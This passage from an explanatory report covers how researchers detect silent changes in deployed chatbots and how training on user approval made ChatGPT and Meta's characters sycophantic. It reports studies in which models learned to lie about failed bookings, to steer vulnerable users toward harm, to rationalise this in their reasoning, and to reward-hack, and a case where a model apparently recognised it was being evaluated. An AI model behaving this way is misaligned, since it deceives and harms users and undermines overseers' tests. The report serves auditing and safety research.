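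Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the table shows the results of that expanded test. Their breakdown of the answers still shows the original result. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent on the primes alone and rose from 70.4 to 99.8 per cent on the composites.

The 70.4 per cent seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version almost always answered "prime". The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor used harder numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30. The March version apparently recognised easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

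The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638 in March. The instruction had helped the March version, which scored only 59.6 per cent when Chen and colleagues left it out. The objection was therefore right about capability, but as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, somebody whose software relied on the old behaviour may find such a change just as disruptive as a real loss of ability.

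The study also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had publicly named and dated. It showed how much an update can change a chatbot's behaviour, but it could not detect a silent update, meaning a change in behaviour that the company does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker and thought users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but he added that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

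### How many questions a test needs

Rare behaviour is expensive to find. If a chatbot does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, the method used for the painkiller question shows that a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 conversations. For a popular chatbot, one in 10,000 is not a small number of people. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, cite a figure from OpenAI's chief executive of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, the behaviour would occur 80,000 times a week.

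Detecting a change in a more common behaviour also takes more questions than one might expect. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2 per cent of a certain kind of request in March and 3 per cent in June. The tester wants only a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level), and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real difference of this size (the power). The standard formula gives the number of prompts for each version:

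n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,820

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With about 3,800 prompts per version, the tester would expect 76 refusals in March and 114 in June. With 500 prompts per version, the tester would expect 10 and 15, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Kaplan rewords each question six times, and because these versions are not independent, treats the whole group as one unit in the statistics. Kaplan also cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small, which makes chance differences look real.

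A tester who checked an unchanged model every hour at the 5 per cent significance level would get about 438 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which will cause it to miss some small changes.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting refusals uses only a small part of the information in an answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the full text instead. Their test collects several answers to each prompt from two sources, which can be two companies' versions of one model or one service at two different times. It then measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, which is a word or piece of a word. The distance between the sources is

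distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. To find out whether a distance is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and counts how often a random split gives one at least as large.

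Gao and colleagues tried this by asking the model to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against two kinds of alteration. One was watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The other was quantisation, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantisation.

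They then examined 31 endpoints, meaning particular models as served by particular providers. All served one of four versions of Llama, whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the originals themselves for comparison. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and one of them gave answers that differed from the original Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code is published, so others can repeat the test.

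A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a programming task, the distance between two providers was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy. A more basic limitation is that nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a commercial chatbot's model. A related test in *DiFR* (2025) has the same limitation, because it uses the probabilities from a local copy to check whether an API's tokens are distributed as they should be. Testers can only compare ChatGPT or Claude with its own earlier outputs. This can reveal a change after the first sample, but not whether the first sample came from the model that the company had tested for safety.

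### Small changes and partial changes

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods against a hypothetical provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Methods that relied on text alone did badly. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantised version of the same model. When asked what it was, a model gave its family name at best, and a system prompt could make it claim to be something else. Comparing answers for an exact match also failed, even at settings that should remove randomness. None of 100 answers from the APIs matched those from a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

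Model equality testing also performed poorly when the provider substituted the quantised model for only some requests. When 20 per cent of requests went to the quantised model, the test detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. Companies can create similar mixtures in consumer chatbots without intending to deceive, for example by routing some messages to a smaller model. If a company runs an A/B test and keeps each user in one group, a tester with a single account will see either the whole change or none of it.

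Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more informative. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and some APIs return the highest ones. An ordinary answer shows only the token that the software drew using those probabilities.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap monitor. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model is the same, partly because the provider processes requests in batches whose contents vary. The monitor therefore averages the values over multiple requests and compares the averages from two periods, using the same shuffling procedure as model equality testing. In laboratory trials, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, or further training, on one example.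 This worked even though the example had nothing to do with the letter "x", because even a small training step shifts weights throughout the model.

For more than four months in 2025, the researchers ran the monitor every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they probably missed smaller ones. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. They found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, which included a dated GPT-4o snapshot. This is modest evidence that the snapshots OpenAI offers to programmers stay fixed.

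No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Providers can also make the method harder to use. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, returned log probabilities, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API did not offer them. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This raised the cost of one-token tests on OpenRouter.

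### Prompts on the edge

Much of the same group then developed a method that doesn't need log probabilities, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, a model should always give its most probable token, but when two are nearly tied, rounding and small differences in computation can change which one it gives from one run to the next. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two tokens.

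The tester finds such prompts by trying short random ones three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each prompt 50 times as a reference and regularly takes three more samples. Three samples are too few to rely on for a single prompt, because a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged results across five prompts, and in their field trial counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

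They measured each method's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher difference score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly costs below are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester needs | Yearly cost | AUC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz of 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 | The cost, and a provider could recognise the questions |
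| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 | Small or partial changes |
| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 | Most endpoints do not return them |
| Near-tie prompts | Control of temperature and a visible first word | $2.20 | 0.90 | Some models have no usable prompts, or hide their first words |

All the figures come from the group that invented the last two methods, and the near-tie result is from a slightly different set of models and changes. The cost advantage is so large that these caveats hardly matter. Model equality testing is less accurate here than Gao and colleagues' results might suggest, because many of these changes were deliberately tiny.

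In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the near-tie method found eight lasting changes. One was confirmed in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. The trial used inexpensive endpoints, so it provides little evidence about the flagship models behind the best-known chatbots. Like log-probability tracking, the method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or an edited system prompt.

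### Testing the app

Chat apps normally do not show users log probabilities or let them set the temperature, and terms of service may restrict automated testing. Researchers who want to know what the public sees usually have to repeat ordinary prompts, sometimes by hand.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT app in 28 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Another model played a user with delusional, manic or conspiratorial ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. They ran the same scenarios through the API in another 28 conversations, using model names that OpenAI provides so that developers can evaluate the chat models. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With GPT-5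 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so a tester could not apply a standard correction to API results.

In a second test two months later, through the same API name, GPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The name, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias, so a change of snapshot could explain the reversal. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and agreement between the graders was only moderate. But the difference for GPT-4o was large, and it appeared whether people or a model did the grading.

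*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) is the most persistent test of consumer apps. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to score 40 actions by US presidents and 15 possible reforms from −5 to +5. He ran each prompt twice a day in a fresh temporary chat, producing 16,500 judgements. Because the second run immediately followed the first, the difference between them measured ordinary randomness. The two runs differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and 0.55 for Mistral.

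Vasilyev identified three changes that had left little or no trace in the apps. Mistral's answers shifted in the middle of the month, when its chat interface changed, and did not shift back. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 usually said that its training data ended in January 2026, but on six days it said August, and its scores changed on exactly those days. A sudden change in a chatbot's statements about itself can be a useful clue, even though such statements are unreliable. The on-and-off pattern looks more like routing or a trial than a permanent update, though only Anthropic could confirm this.

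Vasilyev's experiment shows that one person with a fixed set of questions can detect changes in a consumer chatbot. But answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day, probably because he shuffled the order of the questions each morning. Without the paired runs, he might have mistaken some of that difference for daily drift in the chatbots.

### Drift that fixed questions can miss

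Kaplan created drift to measure how well a test could detect it. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, then asked whether they would accept human oversight, seek resources for themselves or comply with harmful requests. As a check, he compared two samples from the same unchanged model, and the test detected no difference.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. Even when three quarters of its training material was harmful, its answers with reasoning switched on looked the same as those of a model trained only on good advice, and they got visibly worse only at 90 per cent. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share increased. Companies adjust this setting in their products, as OpenAI did when it shortened ChatGPT's thinking times in January 2026. A change in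 thinking time might therefore expose drift that an earlier test had missed, although Kaplan's experiment does not show that large commercial models behave this way.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment, because the model appeared to have recognised that it was being evaluated.

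### Inferring a policy from real conversations

Researchers can avoid artificial questions by studying conversations that people actually had. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) used about 47,000 turns of conversation to estimate how vulnerable users are treated by three companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. After filtering, the data included 47 conversations with Replika and 98 with Character.AI, all donated by users. The other 386 came from a four-week study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions, which the researchers had built on GPT-4.1.

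The model Gemini 3 Flash sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as internal distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or emotional validation. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But it missed roughly two thirds of the replies that pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, so the published rates for these replies are too low.

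From these labels, the researchers estimated each chatbot's response policy, which is the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In their version,

P(reply | message) ∝ exp(Q(message, reply))

where Q is the estimated long-run value of giving that kind of reply to that kind of message. This is not the reward that the developer used in training, which the transcripts cannot reveal. In aggregate, the method was also barely better at predicting replies than simply counting how often each one occurred, though it did do better in rare situations.

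The policies differed most when users expressed internal distress. The GPT-4.1 chatbot was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its conversations involved 112 different characters. These differences reflect the datasets as much as the products, since donors chose what to share and the GPT-4.1 chatbot was not ChatGPT.

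The GPT-4.1 chatbot also changed over the four weeks. When users expressed internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The combined category of pushback, boundary-setting and referrals rose by nearly 4 points a week, but pushback made up only 8 per cent of that increase. In a more tentative comparison, users with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness received fewer follow-up questions about distressing events.

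Chu and colleagues rightly argue that an audit based on isolated prompts would miss this kind of change, because it appeared only over repeated conversations with the same people. The cause is less clear. The mix of user messages stayed roughly the same from week to week, and the decline remained when the researchers corrected for small differences in that mix. But what people disclosed within each category of message may have changed, and the chatbot's memory of them was also growing.

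## 2024 to 2025: Training chatbots on users' approval

Outside tests seldom show why a chatbot has changed, but OpenAI and Meta have published detailed accounts of how training a chatbot to give answers that users like can change it. In April 2025, such training helped make an update to ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. For more than a year, Meta trained the chatbot characters in its messaging apps to increase engagement, but it did not describe the process in a paper until 2026.

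### How a rating becomes a behaviour

Developers usually use ratings to train a reward model, then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x. This lets them train the chatbot on huge numbers of new answers that no user has rated.

The standard method uses pairs of answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce

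loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and the conversation so far, and r is the score the reward model gives an answer. The function σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choice the person made.

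Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a poem. The reward model scores a candid answer 1.2 and a flattering one 0.4, but the user picks the flattering one. The difference is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8, so σ is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the flattering answer's score and lowers the candid one's. If the user had picked the candid answer, the loss would have been 0.37 and the adjustment less than half as large. After enough votes for flattery, the reward model will score flattering answers above candid ones, even for poems that nobody has rated.

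Users usually give a thumb or heart to a single answer, without a second one for comparison. In that case, the developer can train the reward model to estimate the probability *p* that an answer will get a thumbs-up. The loss is −ln(p) if the user gave a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − p) if not.

Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and the developer trains it on the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward. Developers normally combine several rewards, for example for accuracy, safety and popularity, and give each a weight. Adding a new reward therefore reduces the influence of the old ones, even if nobody changes them.

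### An early warning from simulated users

Five months before the ChatGPT episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) tested what this kind of training might do in the worst case. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers retrained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the retrained version, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

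| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
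| Politics | An opinion on a contested subject | To agree, however extreme the user's view |

In these trials all the users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy trial with a mixed population. Most users now rated sensible advice highly, while a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", still rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. It told them apart using the users' background descriptions. Descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint.

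A standard set of test questions can miss this behaviour. The harmful models often did no worse than the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the models' scores did not differ from the original's. The benchmark prompts didn't contain the clues that set off the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had the model reason before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

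Two safeguards worked only in part. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful-looking conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about reservations, but it learned instead to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice.

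The experiment used no real users, and its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues conceded that the advice setting was unrealistic, but argued that the 2 per cent result makes realism less important, since only a few real users need to behave like the simulated ones. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that those few would rate often and consistently enough for the model to learn the pattern. The simulated users rated far more reliably than real ones do. To check whether the result was specific to one model, the researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour increased there too.

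### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta soon supplied evidence from real users, though not about whether training leads chatbots to single out vulnerable people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta AI, the company's general assistant, to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict which answers would get one.

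They compared three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version earned 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28 per cent more. Hearts are so rare that the baseline earned only about 1,000 per million prompts, compared with roughly 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from about 1 to 19 per cent, while the aggressive version's increase is clearly more than chance.

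The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also started saying goodbye unprompted, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. "Bye" appeared in 0.7 per cent of the baseline's answers and 2.8 per cent of the aggressive version's. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

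The helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the aggressive one, and the safety score fell in both, so Han and colleagues were too generous in describing the result as raising approval while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers found the change of tone with a simple sentiment classifier and by reading examples, but acknowledged that they did not expect these methods to reveal subtler changes at scale. Because users had defined the reward, the developer also knew less about what it was training for than it would with most rewards.

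### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI said that the updated model would save memories at better moments and solve science and maths problems better. It also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", but not any new training signal. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets an update* (2025) noted on 26 April that there was, as usual, no official changelog. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning that it flatters people.

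Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, then edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version first, according to Fortune, so free and paying customers could have been using different models under the same name for part of Tuesday.

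OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, on 2 May, was much more informative. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the reward based on clicks had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

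Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But GPT-4o had already learned from users' approval in another form. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. The thumbs ratings may therefore have pushed an existing tendency to please people too far.

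### What OpenAI could have seen

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by expert staff and a small A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some of the experts said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to the experts' impressions and launched the update.

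*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had produced many candidate versions and tested a handful of them on users. Users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolong conversations and to validate people with exaggerated praise.

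OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the team raised the problem there but never entered it as a formal test result. If so, OpenAI knew more than its post implied, although the decision-makers may not have seen all of it.

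The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it could show whether users liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' clicks and then judged it by users' clicks, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well.

OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against flattering users. The danger was already known. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not yet use their work in launch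 decisions. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users seeking dangerous help.

Some of this is hindsight. Expert testers probably have reservations about most updates, and OpenAI has not published how often similar doubts turned out to be unfounded. But waiting would have done little harm. Delaying the update a week to measure flattery would have kept it out of a service that 500 million people used every week.

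It is not certain which model OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the snapshot of 20 November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG. GG seems more likely, because OpenAI wrote of returning to the "previous" version and its release notes list an update on 27 March, but neither of its two posts named the snapshot. Altman said that the last "couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which would include GG, so restoring GG would have removed only the worst of the flattery.

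ChatGPT continued to act as a yes-man for some people through the spring and summer, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

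OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on trials, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promises about communication, which are the easiest to check. It now announces small changes of style. On 16 March 2026, for example, it wrote in its release notes that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". It did not explain why the model had been writing these teasers, which look designed to keep people reading. This is still an improvement on August 2024, when OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer and admitted that it could not say exactly how the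 answers differed.

Known limitations appear less often in the notes. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode warned of odd changes in pitch and unintended sounds resembling adverts or background music. But the entries for the October 2025 and February, March and May 2026 updates to the fast models used for everyday conversations describe improvements and no known faults. The entry explaining the shortened thinking times of 10 January 2026 is dated 4 February, more than three weeks later.

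The promise to block launches is much harder to check, since a model that OpenAI holds back may leave no public trace. GPT-5, released in August 2025, offers indirect evidence. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas, and the experts Hill and Valentino-DeVries consulted agreed it was safer. This suggests OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that anyone now has the power to stop a popular update.

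OpenAI also said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Whether this corrects the bias in quick ratings depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because someone may return every day to a chatbot that flatters them. HH had beaten its rivals on daily return as well as on immediate preference. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. OpenAI was also still under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

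### Fifteen generations of Meta's characters

OpenAI treated the flattery as an unintended result of trying to improve ChatGPT. Meta, by contrast, openly made engagement the goal of a product that lets people create AI characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the characters. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch on 29 July 2024 and released the other eight, V8 to V15, between August 2024 and March 2025.

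Meta began each cycle by filtering recent conversations for safety and privacy, then chose a varied sample in which no single character accounted for more than 3 per cent. Paid annotators compared pairs of answers and picked the more engaging one, and Meta trained reward models on their choices with the pairwise loss given above. It then retrained the chatbot using rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, and ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10 per cent of traffic in each group.

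Meta also trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation within 10 minutes, sending a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing a comment. It ended up using only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, and only as extra scores for choosing among candidate answers. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. People tended not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a sensible clarifying question, and to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The prediction models could also score well by detecting a romantic role-play, for example, instead of evaluating the answer.

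Meta trained two versions that differed only in the age of their training conversations, and the one trained on recent conversations produced 10.6 per cent more engagement depth. Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 was little better than chance at predicting annotators' choices in live chats from the following months. Like the developers of the self-feeding chatbot, Meta therefore had good reason to retrain often.

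Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period, such as the share of days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at all. The table shows the change in each measure compared with the version already in use. It also shows the "win rate", which is how often the reward model scored the new version's answer above the old one's, for prompts from the public and from Meta's own testers.

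| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9, September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10, September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11, October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12, November 2024 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13, January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
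| V14, February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15, March 2025 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. In their figures, only six versions raised both measures, because V8 slightly lowered breadth. Only four (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had gains on both that were statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Even so, an 18 or 19 per cent increase in activity from a single update is very large for a product of this size.

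Some of the gain came from adding pictures rather than from learning what people like. V9 introduced pictures on request, which by themselves raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, about as much as the whole update did. In V10 the characters began to send pictures unprompted, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of that version's engagement. Depth can also mislead as a measure of success, because it leaves out people who stop using the product. If half the users send 2 messages and half send 20, the average is 11, and it rises to 20 if the first half leave. Such departures probably explain little of the increase in depth, since breadth also rose in the versions where depth rose most.

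### The version that failed

V12 had the best score of any version on public prompts, where the reward model rated it above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time. On internal prompts, its win rate was only 43.7 per cent. V12 hardly changed breadth and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the chatbot too strongly towards answers that the reward model overrated. The win rates were part of Meta's offline checks, so Meta could probably see the gap between them before the release.

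After V12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65 per cent, with 60 as the ideal. Nie and colleagues write that the next three versions stayed within this limit, but their results show V14 at 68.1 per cent on public prompts. V14 still produced the largest gain in breadth, and V11 had also done well despite exceeding the limit. The gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, may be a better warning sign, but almost any rule would fit data with only one clear failure.

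The training had other side effects. The characters overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, and answered Hindi speakers in English. Meta reduced all three problems with targeted training data and other fixes. It also hid emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Some abilities unrelated to chat declined. V7 scored 66.6 per cent on one programming test, compared with 86.0 per cent for the Llama model that Meta had started from.

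Another mistake came from the pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Scores are therefore a poor guide to how answers to different prompts compare. When Meta looked for difficult prompts by picking those with low average scores, it got four times too many from role-play and romantic conversations, which tended to score lower because of their length. It switched to picking prompts whose candidate answers had widely varying scores.

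The characters became better at staying in character, which Nie and colleagues call steerability. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions, as judged by another language model, fell from 26.6 per cent in V2 to 5.8 per cent in V8. Scores on a general instruction-following test rose from 59.2 per cent in V2 to 84.8 per cent in V7. Most of this improvement came before the public launch, when annotators were marking broken instructions and rewriting bad answers, so it is not evidence that learning from the public makes a chatbot better at following instructions. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell less, from about 27 to 16 per cent over the whole project.

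### Safety measures, and what outsiders knew

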